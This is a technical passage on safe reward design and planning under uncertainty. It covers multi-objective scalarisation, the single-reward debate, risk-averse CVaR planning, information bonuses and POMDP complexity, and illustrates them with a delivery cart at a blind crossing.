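The coin toss has an average outcome of (5, 5), so its utility under the worst-goal rule is 5. But its utility in each run is 0, because the lower score is always 0. The balanced policy has a utility of 4 under either calculation. The two calculations always agree for a weighted sum, so designers who use only weighted sums never have to choose between them. The technical literature calls the utility of the average outcome "scalarised expected returns" and the average utility per run "expected scalarised returns".

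Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, illustrate when each option is appropriate. A company that processes thousands of videos a day cares about average power use and average delay. A patient goes through a treatment once, and gains nothing if other patients' outcomes balance theirs. They add a third option, applying the rule at every step, which suits cases like car collisions. The risk of injury rises steeply with the force of the impact, so many gentle bumps don't add up to one violent crash.

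For most safety goals, utility per run is the better choice, since a safe trip for one pedestrian does not make up for an injury to another. But a limit on a rate, such as one collision in ten thousand trips, applies only to the average, because each trip either has a collision or doesn't. Utility per run also doesn't guarantee that the worst run will be acceptable. The designer still averages the utilities, so many good trips can outweigh a rare disaster unless u assigns the disaster a low enough value.

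Scoring whole runs, unlike scoring each step separately, also lets an agent offset a later risk with an earlier success. If a cart's score for the day is the lower of its total speed and total safety, careful driving in the morning can make up for a reckless crossing in the afternoon.

Mertens and colleagues tested the options on an invented work schedule in which three employees share three tasks involving toxic substances for 30 days. An employee's daily dose depends on the task and the employee's skill, and harm rises sharply around 25 units a day or 400 a month. When the program maximised utility per run, it rotated the staff, which kept everyone's monthly total near 400, but some went over the daily limit. When it maximised the utility of the average outcome, it protected the two experienced employees at the expense of the least experienced one. A program that multiplied the daily, monthly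 and long-run utilities together put even more of the burden on that employee.

The experiment used three random seeds and a different learning algorithm for each option, so the algorithms may explain part of the difference. The shape of the utility curve also matters because it flattens at high doses, so once an employee is far over the limit, further exposure barely lowers the program's score. Adding more timescales did not help, because the formula still allowed the program to leave one employee unprotected.

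### The dispute over a single reward

Many sensible rules for combining goals are not weighted sums, so it may seem a mistake to give an agent a single number. Researchers debated this in 2021, after four of them at DeepMind published a broad hypothesis about intelligence.

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, proposed that every ability we associate with intelligence can be explained as a means of earning more reward. A squirrel that minimises hunger needs perception to find nuts, memory to recover them and some social cunning to protect them. The program AlphaZero learned openings, tactics and endgames from a reward of only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss at the end of each game. Silver and colleagues think the choice of reward may hardly matter for developing intelligence. In a rich enough world, even an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might learn to use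 tools or found a company.

*Reward is enough* defines reward as a single number at each step. It holds that such a number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time, and a preference for or against risk. It treats learning with several objectives as a specialised problem, and argues that a solution to the general problem also covers the special cases. A footnote distinguishes the paper's hypothesis from co-author Richard Sutton's older reward hypothesis, which states that maximising the expected sum of a single reward can express every goal. The paper is mainly about the abilities an agent acquires while pursuing a reward, and does not claim that a designer can write down a safe one.

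In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that a single reward could produce knowledge, learning and imitation, but object to treating it as the general case. They point out that a single number is a vector of length one, so a method built for vectors also handles single rewards, but a method built for single rewards can't handle vectors. Weighted sums miss policies in concave regions of the Pareto front, and no single number can represent strict priorities. When people's priorities change, an agent that has learned about each goal separately can switch almost at once, while an agent that sees only the total has no basis for changing its behaviour.

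Vamplew and colleagues also object on safety grounds. They compare the pebble collector to a thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips consumes everything to do so. They would rather have an agent compute a set of policies for different trade-offs, so that people can choose one and review that choice after incidents and at regular inspections. If each goal has a separate score, an engineer can ask which trade-off led to an accident and what would have happened under another. They admit that such oversight might fail if the machine is much more intelligent than its overseers.

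There are strong reasons to record a separate score for each goal, but they don't determine what the agent should maximise. An engineer can log speed and safety separately while training the agent on their weighted sum. Keeping the scores separate also doesn't protect goals that nobody included.

### What the theorems rule out

Bowling and colleagues give a mathematical answer to the reward hypothesis, starting from preferences over histories and over gambles between histories. They use four classical axioms: completeness (the designer can compare any two gambles), transitivity (preferences don't form cycles), continuity and independence. Independence means that a designer who prefers A to B still prefers A when the same chance of a third outcome, C, is mixed into both.

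Preferences that satisfy these four axioms always have a utility u for whole histories, and so a single reward exists. The reward for each step is the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far:

reward for a step = u(history including the step) − u(history before it)

However, computing this reward may require remembering everything that has happened. To get a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues need their fifth axiom. It requires that placing the same experience before two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, so the earlier experience can weaken the preference but never reverse it. The factor may depend on the experience but not on the futures.

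The scalarisation rules violate different axioms. Strict priority violates continuity, for example when a designer accepts no chance of a collision for any saving of time. Thresholds and the worst-goal rule violate independence when they apply to the average outcome. Suppose policies are scored as (speed, safety), and the designer wants the most speed with an average safety of at least 4. The designer prefers the balanced policy (4, 4) to the fast one (10, 0), which fails the safety requirement. If each is mixed half-and-half with the cautious policy (0, 10), the balanced mixture averages (2, 7) and the fast mixture (5, 5). Both mixtures are safe enough, so the designer now prefers the fast one. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example for limits on expected cost.

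The worst-goal rule, applied to each run, satisfies the four classical axioms because the designer is maximising an expected utility, and it breaks only the fifth. If the cart has so far earned only speed points, the next four points should go to safety, and if it has earned only safety points, they should go to speed. A single reward can still express this preference, provided whatever computes the reward keeps a record of what the cart has already earned.

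Skalse and Abate find compatible limits, starting with several Markov rewards and a rule for combining them. They keep the discount factor fixed and ask when a single Markov reward would rank every policy in the same order as the rule does. In their first theorem, they prove that this is possible only when the rule amounts to a weighted sum. No single Markov reward can reproduce the rankings given by strict priorities, thresholds or the worst-goal rule, except in degenerate cases such as one reward always being the lowest.

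Skalse and Abate's second theorem concerns risk. A cautious designer may prefer a guaranteed 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists represent such caution by applying a function that flattens as it rises, such as a logarithm, to the total score. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can reproduce any of the standard functions of this kind if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and the equivalence must hold for every conceivable run. A Markov reward can sometimes do so in a particular environment, for instance one where each state can be reached by only one route and so records the history. But the designer would have to know that environment in detail, and the reward would not carry over to another one.

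Some instructions concern what an agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start", and resemble the penalties for side effects. An ordinary reward can express such an instruction in any one known environment, but no single ordinary reward can express a nontrivial one in every environment.

All these limits depend on requiring the reward to rank all policies correctly, which is a demanding standard. Skalse and Abate defend it by arguing that learning in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so the order of the others matters. If the reward only has to make one chosen policy the best, a Markov reward exists for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. A designer could therefore write a reward that selects the balanced policy, but only after finding that policy by other means.

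### Where the two sides disagree

The dispute is largely about what counts as a reward. Silver and colleagues define it as an observation from an environment that may respond to the whole history. Such a reward can be zero until the end of a run and then equal any function of the totals, so they are right that it can represent aversion to risk. Skalse and Abate's theorems cover only rewards that depend on the current state and action, and these cannot, in general, represent aversion to risk.

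Silver and colleagues disagree with Vamplew and colleagues about which problem is the general one and who should combine the goals. In *Reward is enough*, the goals are combined into a single number before the agent receives it as a reward. Vamplew and colleagues want the way the goals are combined to stay visible and open to change.

Researchers also disagree about what to conclude when a goal breaks an axiom. Bowling and colleagues place such a goal outside their formal notion of "goals and purposes". Vamplew and colleagues consider strict priorities a legitimate aim, so they see the failure as a limitation of the single reward. No theorem can settle this disagreement. A designer who insists on a threshold for the average outcome should at least consider whether the reversed preference above is acceptable. A limit on a fleet's total emissions might well justify it, since how much one vehicle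 may emit then depends on how much the others emit.

In principle, a single reward is enough for safety goals that apply to each run and allow some finite trade-off, but either the reward or the agent needs a memory.

### When chance enters the learning

Rules that apply to the average outcome cause problems even earlier, during training. Many agents use value-based learning, such as Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the total reward that will follow each action in each state, and picks the action with the highest estimate. With several goals, each estimate becomes a vector, and the agent uses the scalarisation rule to pick the action. This works if the best action depends only on what can happen from that state onwards. Under a non-linear rule applied to the average outcome, the best action also depends on runs that never reached the state.

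*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) studies this in a tiny problem called Space Traders. A ship carries goods from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. On each leg it can take a slow route that never fails, a direct route that succeeds 90% of the time, or a teleporter that takes no time and succeeds 85% of the time. The agent should take as little time as possible while completing at least 88% of its missions. The best policy is to take the direct route out and the slow route back. This policy succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units of time on average.

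The learning algorithm goes wrong at planet B. From there, the direct route home succeeds 90% of the time, which passes the threshold, and it is faster than the slow route, so the algorithm chooses it. But if the ship also flew direct on the way out, one mission in ten failed before reaching B, and the overall success rate is only 81%. The estimates at B don't account for those earlier failures. Once the algorithm has chosen the direct route home, it can meet the threshold only by taking the slow route out, and the trip then takes 19.9 time units on average.

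In 20 training runs, the standard algorithm found the best policy once, the slow-out, direct-home policy 13 times, and a policy that misses the 88% threshold twice. Those two failures came from noise, because a lucky streak can lift an estimate just above a threshold and make the agent switch to a very different policy. Ding and colleagues reduced the noise by gradually lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each new experience moves the estimates. All 20 runs then ended with the same wrong policy.

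They also tried three repairs, each with a constant and a falling learning rate.

| Method | Best policy found, constant rate | Best policy found, falling rate | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | Already fails here |
| Subtract a point for each failed mission | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 after adding a stop between the choice and the failure (constant rate) |
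| Keep statistics on all runs | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 after changing the travel times so that another policy was best |
| Commit to a whole policy before setting off | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 | The number of policies explodes |

Three actions and two states give nine deterministic policies to compare, and ten states would give 59,049. Ding and colleagues suggest methods that adjust the whole policy at once, but most of these produce policies that choose actions at random, which some applications can't allow. Space Traders is an easy toy problem, with two decisions, complete information and an exact table of estimates. The researchers expect neural networks to do worse, since they add errors of their own.

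### Keeping count after deployment

When the rule applies to each run, the agent needs to know which rewards it has already collected. In Vamplew and Foale's example, where the score is the lower of two totals, the right second step depends on which goal received the first 4 points. The standard solution is to add the rewards collected so far to the state. The agent then treats reaching the second step with (4, 0) as a different situation from reaching it with (0, 4).

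This means that after deployment the agent may also be unable to observe the reward it has collected, since the instruments that measured it in training may be missing.

Vamplew and Foale propose training a second program, a reward model, to predict the missing rewards. This is easier than inferring a reward from human preferences because the true rewards are available in training. But if the agent learned its policy with true rewards, it may perform badly when it switches to predicted ones at deployment. In their example, the model learns that the first step gives an average of (2, 2). That combination never actually occurs, so the agent has no experience of it, and the average doesn't show which goal received the points. If a further action gave 2 points to each goal, the agent would calculate a total of (4, 4) and a score of 4, but the real total would be (6, 2) or (2, 6) and the score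 2.

The paper advises training the agent with the reward model from the start whenever the real rewards will be missing later. The agent can then learn to take the route that is certain to give 3 to each goal, which recovers some but not all of the loss.

An agent needs no record of past rewards if it combines its goals in a weighted sum. It also needs none if its task has no chance events or gives all rewards at the end, because the agent has then always collected the same amount when it reaches a given state. Rules for the average outcome also depend less on a record of the rewards actually received. For these rules, earlier work by Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley already had the agent track expected rewards, which a model can supply equally well before and after deployment.

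### Tiered rewards

Some researchers try to spare designers the search for weights. In surveys that El Mabsout and colleagues cite, 92% of reinforcement learning experts set their rewards by trial and error. Intuition is a poor guide. In *Tiered Reward*, Zhou, Sundara Raman and colleagues (2022) sampled 1,000 rewards for a standard grid world with a goal and a pool of lava. Every reward ranked the goal above ordinary squares and ordinary squares above lava, yet 90.5% led to a dominated policy, meaning that another policy was at least as good at reaching the goal quickly, reaching it reliably and avoiding the lava, and strictly better on at least one of these measures.

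Their remedy is to sort states into tiers and space the rewards far enough apart. With three tiers, where reaching the goal or an obstacle ends the run, the condition is

r(obstacle) < r(ordinary) ÷ (1 − γ) < r(goal)

The middle term, which we can call W, is the discounted total from wandering among ordinary states forever. If a run ends at step τ with a final reward r, its return works out as

return = W + γ^τ × (r − W)

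Reaching the goal adds to the score and hitting an obstacle subtracts from it, and both amounts shrink with delay. A policy that reaches the goal sooner or more often, and obstacles later or less often, therefore always scores higher, so the best-scoring policy can't be dominated. One of the paper's faulty rewards gives −1 for lava, −0.9 for each ordinary square and 0 for the goal. With γ at 0.9, W is −9, and ending quickly in the lava scores higher than a long walk.

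The argument uses only the probabilities of the outcomes, so it should also hold for an agent that acts on observations, as long as the reward calculation can tell the tiers apart. But tiered rewards solve only the easy part of the problem, which is ruling out dominated policies. At the blind crossing, driving on, looking and creeping are all undominated, and the exact reward numbers will determine which one is selected, without anyone having decided how much delay a collision is worth. The numbers also become extreme as tiers are added. At a discount factor of 0.99, each tier below the goal must be more than 100 times worse than the tier above it, so a system with five tiers needs a penalty of over a million at the bottom if the mildest is 1. Zhou and colleagues report that agents learn quickly with tiered rewards, which is useful but doesn't show that the rewards select the right trade-off.

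### Fulfilment priority logic

El Mabsout and colleagues ask the designer for logical relations between goals instead of weights. The designer first expresses each goal as a fulfilment between 0 (complete failure) and 1 (complete success). To state that n goals should all hold, the designer combines their fulfilments f₁ to fₙ with a power mean:

score = ((f₁ᵖ + … + fₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

The number p sets how strict the combination is. The combination is the ordinary average at p = 1 and the geometric mean at p = 0 (taken as a limit), and it approaches the worst-goal rule as p falls towards minus infinity. The logic uses p of 0 or less for "and". With the cart's scores divided by ten, the geometric mean is 0 for both the fast policy and the cautious policy, and 0.4 for the balanced policy, so the balanced policy scores highest.

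Designers can also prioritize safety over speed by adding an offset to the speed score. An offset of 0.5 turns a speed score of x into (x + 0.5) ÷ 1.5, so a score of 0 becomes 1/3. Safety then has the lower score until it catches up, and the agent gains most by improving it first. Unlike strict priority, this leaves speed some influence throughout.

A high combined score also guarantees a minimum for every goal. If the combined score is y, each goal's fulfilment is at least (n(yᵖ − 1) + 1)^(1/p). For two goals and p = −2, a score of 0.5 guarantees 0.38 on each, where an ordinary average of 0.5 would guarantee nothing. (The paper gives 0.38 as the guarantee for a score of 0.9, but by its own formula that score guarantees 0.82.)

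El Mabsout and colleagues recommend the guarantee for safety-critical work, but it covers expected fulfilment, not each run. If a run counts as 1 without a collision and 0 with one, a guarantee of 0.82 still allows a collision in nearly one run in five. Scoring expected fulfilment also ranks the coin toss between the fast and cautious policies above the balanced policy, because the coin toss has an expected fulfilment of (0.5, 0.5) and scores 0.5, while the balanced policy scores 0.4.

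In tests on simulated continuous control, their learning algorithm was up to 500% more sample-efficient than Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used method, so trying out and revising a specification takes less training. The designer still has to choose the fulfilment scales, p and the offsets, and a poorly chosen scale distorts the priorities, as poorly chosen weights do in rewards for automated driving.

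## Pricing danger that the agent cannot see

Any method of combining several goals needs a number that sets how much of one goal to give up for another. At the blind crossing, that number is the collision penalty C. Without the wall, any C above 10 gives the right behaviour.

### Two thresholds

With the wall back, three policies are worth considering. Their expected costs in seconds are:

drive on: 0.1 × C

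look, then creep only after an alarm: 3.35 + 0.01 × C

creep: 10

Driving on and looking first cost the same when 0.1C = 3.35 + 0.01C, so C = 3.35 ÷ 0.09, or about 37. Looking first and creeping cost the same when 3.35 + 0.01C = 10, so C = 665. The cart therefore drives blind below 37, looks first between 37 and 665, and always creeps above 665. (Driving on and creeping break even at 100, but looking first costs only 4.35 there and beats both.)

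The best policy's chance of a collision can only be 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or zero, depending on the collision penalty C, so no value of C produces a rate of 1 in 1,000. A designer who wants that rate needs either a limit on collisions instead of a penalty, or more policies. Suppose the cart could look again after a clear reading, and the errors of the two looks were independent. Driving on only after two clear readings would then have an average total penalty of about 5.6 + 0.001C, and would be the best policy for C between roughly 250 and 4,400. In practice, a parked van that hid the person from the first look would probably hide them from the second too, so the rest of the example allows only one look.

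The thresholds move with the sensor and the street:

| Crossing | Drives blind below | Always creeps above |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 37 | 665 |
| Sensor misses 20% of people instead of 10% | 41 | 338 |
| Person there 1 time in 100 instead of 1 in 10 | 287 | 7,415 |

A designer who tunes C by watching the cart at the first crossing can't tell 200 from 600, because the cart looks before crossing with either value. At the quiet crossing in the last row, the cart looks if C is 600 but not if C is 200. Not looking there is correct if the designer would accept at most 200 seconds of delay to prevent a collision. But if the designer chose 200 only because it seemed to work on a busy street, they haven't decided whether the cart should look at the quiet crossing.

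The agent's model of its sensor matters as much as C. Suppose the sensor misses 20% of people, but the model uses a figure of 10%, and C is 500. Alarms occur in 12.5% of cases, so looking first takes 3.25 seconds on average, and the cart hits someone in 2% of crossings. The true average total for looking first is 3.25 + 0.02 × 500 = 13.25, more than the 10 for creeping. But the agent calculates 3.35 + 0.01 × 500 = 8.35 from the 10% figure, so it keeps looking first.

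Trusting the sensor too little does less harm than trusting it too much. If the sensor misses 10% and the model assumes 20%, the cart creeps and takes 10 seconds per crossing when 8.35 was possible. That is a loss of 1.65 seconds, compared with 3.25 for too much trust. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, found the same asymmetry in simulated diagnosis, where an agent that overrated its tests committed too early, while one that underrated them mostly wasted money on extra tests. On the tiger problem, agents still chose the right door more than 96.7% of the time with errors of up to 15 percentage points.

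When the wall blocks the agent's view, C must fall within a range that depends on the sensor's error rate and on how many people use the street. Controllers built on linear models can be similarly sensitive to small errors in their assumptions about their sensors.

### What the average hides

After a clear reading, the cart believes there is a 1.2% chance that a person is there. With C at 500, driving on has an expected penalty of 5.8 seconds, which is less than 10, so the cart drives. The actual penalty is zero in about 85 of 86 crossings and 500 seconds in the other. An agent that compares averages treats this gamble exactly like a certain delay of 5.8 seconds.

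That treatment is right if C reflects how the designer really weighs hitting someone against saving time, and if the agent's belief is accurate. It goes wrong if C was a rough guess, if the belief is too confident, or if the designer would refuse a 1-in-86 chance of hitting someone no matter how much time it saved.

A method from September 2026 changes how the agent prices each step. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, replace the average over the belief with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction α of cases. The cost of an action becomes

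CVaR of its immediate cost over the belief + γ × expected cost from the next belief onwards

With α = 5% at the crossing, the worst 5% of the belief consists of the 1.16% where a person is there, with a penalty of 500, and another 3.84% where nobody is, with a penalty of 0. The average penalty over that 5% is 0.0116 × 500 ÷ 0.05 = 116. Driving on after a clear reading now looks far worse than creeping.

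Earlier methods applied CVaR to other quantities. Static CVaR averages the total costs of the worst runs, so the planner has to track the whole distribution of totals. Iterated CVaR averages over the worst beliefs the agent might hold one step ahead. In Pariente and Indelman's formulations, both still use the plain average for the cost of a single step. A cart that already has its clear reading and has only one decision left would therefore calculate a cost of 5.8 under either method and drive.

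Because only the cost calculation changes, an engineer can put the new cost into an existing planner. Such planners usually represent a belief by particles, which are weighted guesses at the state. To calculate an action's cost, the program takes the guesses with the highest costs until they make up a fraction α of the total weight, then averages their costs.

Pariente and Indelman prove bounds on two errors. The first arises because the planner samples only some of the beliefs it might hold in future. Its bound does not depend on α, since the program computes the tail cost directly from the particles and samples only what follows. The second arises because the particles approximate the true belief imperfectly. Its bound contains a single factor of 1/α, whereas in iterated CVaR the factor multiplies at every step. With α at 10% and five steps to go, the factor is 10 in their bound and 100,000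 in iterated CVaR.

By the paper's formula, the particle bound needs about 7,800 particles for ten decisions at α = 10% with 95% confidence, even in the most favourable case. The experiments used 200. Pariente and Indelman acknowledge the gap and point to good results with fewer particles than the bound requires. A more basic limit is that the bounds cover only how accurately the planner computes the risk-adjusted cost under its own model, so they don't cap collisions. If the model has the wrong miss rate for the cart's sensor, the guarantee doesn't carry over to the real cart.

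CVaR also can't account for danger that has been dropped from the belief. Lemberg and Indelman (2025), in *Online Hybrid-Belief POMDP with Coupled Semantic-Geometric Models*, study robots that must work out both where objects are and what they are. With 5 possible classes and 10 objects, there are 5¹⁰ (almost ten million) combinations, so programs commonly discard the unlikely ones and rescale the probabilities of the rest. This makes the belief overconfident, and if a discarded combination is the true one, the robot can't assess its risk. A cart that dropped every possibility below 2% would drop the possibility of a person after a clear reading. The calculated penalty for driving on would then be 0 both on average and in the worst 5% of cases, for any C. Lemberg and Indelman show how to sum over all the combinations efficiently, but only for fixed sequences of actions and for rewards with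 a particular structure.

### What the caution costs

At C = 500 and α = 5%, the cart no longer looks before acting. Without a look, the chance of a person is 10%, so the worst 5% of outcomes all involve one, and driving on carries the full penalty of 500. A clear reading lowers that penalty only to 116, which is still far above the penalty of 10 for creeping. The cart would therefore creep after either reading, and looking would only add 2 seconds. It creeps straight away for a penalty of 10, although looking first and driving on after a clear reading would average 8.35.

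To make the agent look first again, the designer would have to lower C. Under the new cost, looking first comes to 3.35 + 0.2C, which beats creeping only if C is below about 33, a twentieth of 665. At this end of the band, taking the worst 5% has the same effect as multiplying C by 20, so the designer now has to choose both C and the percentage carefully, instead of C alone.

Caution helps if the sensor is worse than specified. If it misses 20% of people, twice the specified rate, the total penalty is 10 for creeping and 13.25 for looking first. Creeping therefore saves 3.25 per crossing in that case, but loses 1.65 seconds if the sensor meets its specification. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how far the designer trusts the sensor, which neither C nor α represents.

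Pariente and Indelman tested the method with α at 10% on four simulated tasks, over 500 runs each, using two standard planners. In a chase game, stepping into a danger area earned +10 nine times in ten and −90 otherwise, which averages to zero. One planner spent 4.03 steps per run in the area when it used ordinary averages and 0.04 when it used the new cost. This is the paper's most striking result, but the random penalty contributes as much to it as hidden state does, since an agent that knew its exact position would face the same gamble.

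In a task where a robot pushes an object past an obstacle, collisions fell by about 40% with both planners, from 2.83 to 1.78 per run and from 2.79 to 1.66. But the share of runs that reached the goal also fell, from 68% to 27% and from 64% to 33%. Per completed push, the cautious robots had more collisions than the ordinary ones. Pariente and Indelman attribute this to the choice of α, because the route to the goal runs close to the obstacle and the method disfavors any belief that gives noticeable weight to a collision.

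In a navigation task, the cautious version did better even on mean return, scoring −23 against −104 for the same planner using ordinary costs. The ordinary version would have scored at least as high if it had truly maximised the mean, but each planner had only four seconds to search per step, so the cautious cost must have steered an imperfect search towards better routes. The researchers had also tuned every planner's settings for the CVaR measure, which put the ordinary versions at a disadvantage.

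The method accounts for danger one step at a time. It doesn't control how bad a whole run can get, and Pariente and Indelman warn that it may underestimate the danger when bad steps tend to occur together.

### When looking pays for itself

In a POMDP, looking earns no reward of its own. A look is worth what it saves on the next decision, which is nothing unless some reading would change that decision. If C is below 15, the cart drives on even after an alarm. If C is above 865, it creeps even after a clear reading. Between those values, a look saves some time, with a peak of 7.65 seconds when C is 100. It saves more than the 2 seconds it takes when C is between 37 and 665.

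Cooper and Velasquez derive the general condition for a simple case with two equally likely states, a test that is right with probability p, a reward R⁺ for the correct choice and R⁻ for the wrong one. One test pays for itself if

(p − ½) × (R⁺ − R⁻) > cost of the test

In the tiger problem, listening once with a test that is right 85% of the time raises the chance of opening the safe door from 50% to 85%. The safe door's reward is 110 higher than the tiger's, so listening before opening a door raises the expected reward by 0.35 × 110 = 38.5. The penalty for listening is only 1, so the agent has reason to listen without a curiosity bonus.

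CVaR of the immediate cost breaks the rule that a look is worth nothing if it doesn't change the agent's action. With C = 5 and α = 5%, driving on at once costs 5, because the chance of a person exceeds 5%. Looking and then driving on regardless costs 2 for the look plus an average of about 1.7 for the drive, because the reading is usually clear, which shrinks the tail. The cart would therefore spend 2 seconds on a reading that it then ignores. Nobody would choose so low a C, but the example shows that a tail cost rewards the agent for becoming more certain, even when the added certainty doesn't change what it does.

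Many designers deliberately reward certainty by adding a term that depends on the agent's belief, usually the drop in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. A POMDP with such a reward is called a ρ-POMDP. In some tasks, such as mapping a building, reducing uncertainty is the true objective. *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (2025) argues that rewards on states serve such tasks only indirectly. But at the crossing, the designer wants no collisions and little delay, and certainty is a means to both.

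A bonus for information still helps there if the planner can't look far enough ahead. Cooper and Velasquez hid a target in one of 64 squares and gave the agent noisy scans that each covered half the grid. A single scan barely narrows the possibilities, so a planner that looked only two steps ahead found no benefit in scanning, and the agent located the target 2.5% of the time. With a moderate bonus, it located the target 66.5% of the time. A bonus a hundred times larger raised that to 98%, but the agent scanned so much that its total reward was lower. When rewarded for information alone, the agent scanned until its time ran out and never chose a square.

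Cooper and Velasquez argue that the right weight for the bonus is exactly 1 and needs no tuning. They derive it from active inference, a theory that treats perception and action as a single process of statistical inference. Information and reward then share a unit, the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. But their agents use the task's ordinary rewards without converting them, so the bonus's effective weight depends on the units of those rewards. A look at the crossing yields 0.18 nats. If delay is measured in seconds, the bonus is worth 0.18 seconds and barely shifts the thresholds. Measuring delay in minutes makes it worth 11 seconds, and the cart then looks first whatever the value of C. The bonus for one stationary pedestrian eventually runs out because the cart has a limited amount to learn, but on a street where people come and go, the cart could keep collecting it.

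More certainty also does not always make an agent safer. In a simulated inspection of eight components, the penalty was 50 for a missed fault and 5 for a false alarm. The bonus raised the share of correct verdicts from 73.0% to 87.9% because the extra tests reduced false alarms. Missed faults were already rare, at 0.07 per run without the bonus and 0.08 with it. The total reward fell from −17.9 to −20.6.

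The agent's choices also depend on how the bonus is defined. *Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs* (2016) compares rewarding an agent for gaining information with rewarding it for having little uncertainty, and gives an example in which only the reward for gaining information favours the riskier action. *Task-Directed Exploration in Continuous POMDPs for Robotic Manipulation of Articulated Objects* (2022) restricts the bonus to uncertainty that bears on the task. Without a restriction like this, a cart could earn the bonus by reading shop signs that are irrelevant to its task.

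A designer who wants the bonus only as a hint to the planner can cancel its effect on the final choice. The technique is potential-based reward shaping. The designer picks a function Φ that scores beliefs, and the extra reward for a step from belief b to belief b′ is

γΦ(b′) − Φ(b)

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) credits the extension from states to beliefs to Eck and colleagues in 2016. If γ is 1, the shaping terms add up over a run to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. All policies share the start, but an agent can influence where it ends, so Φ must be zero at the end. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states the same requirement for tasks of finite length.

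An information bonus almost has this form, with Φ equal to minus the remaining uncertainty, but it doesn't set Φ to zero at the end. Doing so would give the cart a final reward, as it sets off, equal to whatever uncertainty it still has. Every policy would then collect the same total bonus, so the bonus could speed up the search for a good policy without changing which policy is best.

There is one good reason to let the bonus change the policy. In *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows*, Heinonen, Biferale and colleagues (2022) simulated an insect tracking a smell upwind and counted how many more steps it took than the direct route required.

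| Policy | Extra steps, correct model | Extra steps, air more turbulent than the model |
|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal for the model | 39.1 | 349.1 |
| Seek information only | 75.5 | 174.5 |
| Seek information, but count distance | 43.8 | 179.4 |
| Act as if the source were about to become visible | 97.9 | 1,852.1 |

The near-optimal policy performed best when the model was right, but much worse than both information-seeking policies when it was wrong. The policy that also counted distance did almost as well when the model was right and kept nearly all the protection when it was wrong. It was the best of the four when the air was less turbulent than the model assumed. These results come from one kind of search, in which the only drawback of gathering extra information is the time it takes. They suggest that a modest preference for information can protect against a bad model with little loss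 of performance, provided that looking isn't itself dangerous.

### Places that look the same

So far, the cart has kept a belief about the parts of its environment it cannot see. Many learned controllers react only to the latest observation, and for them a penalty can encourage opposite actions in places that look alike.

Suppose the cart passes two blind crossings with identical walls and has no time to look. A person is there 30% of the time at the crossing beside a school and 1% of the time at the one beside a warehouse. With C at 100, the expected penalty for driving on is 30 at the school and 1 at the warehouse, so the cart should creep past the school and drive past the warehouse. A memoryless agent has a single entry for "wall ahead", so its estimate of the penalty settles at the average over all its crossings. If the cart's round includes nine warehouse crossings for each school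 crossing, that average is 3.9, and the cart drives past the school at full speed. If the delivery schedule changes so that the round visits both equally often, the average rises to 15.5 and the cart creeps past both, even though the reward function has not changed.

No value of C makes the cart creep past the school crossing and drive past the warehouse crossing. On the first round, it drives past both if C is below about 256 and creeps past both if C is above that. Remembering the last turn would be enough for the cart to treat the two crossings differently.

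*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) calls this state aliasing, and notes that a model can make perfectly consistent predictions from such a merged state and still guide the agent to the wrong action. The confusion can also spread to earlier choices, because most learning methods judge an action partly by the estimated value of the situation it leads to. If one corridor ends in a dark room with a treasure and another ends in an equally dark room with a tiger, the agent values both corridors at the average of the two. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) shows that this error grows with the gap between the true belief and the belief that the agent's limited memory supports. The error disappears if the part of the program that estimates values can see the full state during training.

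A memoryless agent may even do best by acting at random, which few designers would want at a crossing. For example, suppose a robot has to reach a charger lying between two spots that look the same to it. It must go right from one and left from the other, so always going the same way leaves it stuck half the time, while choosing at random at each step gets it there eventually. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), citing work by Singh and colleagues from 1994, adds that the best memoryless policy can be strictly worse than the best policy with memory.

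### What no method can promise to compute

The thresholds of 37 and 665 came from comparing a few policies by hand. With one look, the cart has six fixed policies, including the perverse one that drives after an alarm and creeps after a clear reading. With up to two looks it has 38, with three 1,446, and with five more than four trillion. This example stays manageable because, if the errors are independent, only the number of alarms and clear readings matters, but other problems may have no such shortcut.

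Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, prove how hard the general case is. They call an algorithm fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. P contains the problems that fast algorithms can solve. NP contains the problems whose solutions a fast algorithm can check, and PSPACE contains those that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists expect NP and PSPACE to be larger than P, but nobody has proved it.

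No fast algorithm can guarantee a policy within a given fraction of the best for every POMDP with a fixed number of steps, unless P equals PSPACE. Even if the agent is restricted to memoryless policies, no fast algorithm can give this guarantee unless P equals NP. For some tasks with no fixed end, earlier work by Madani and colleagues showed that no algorithm, however slow, can give it.

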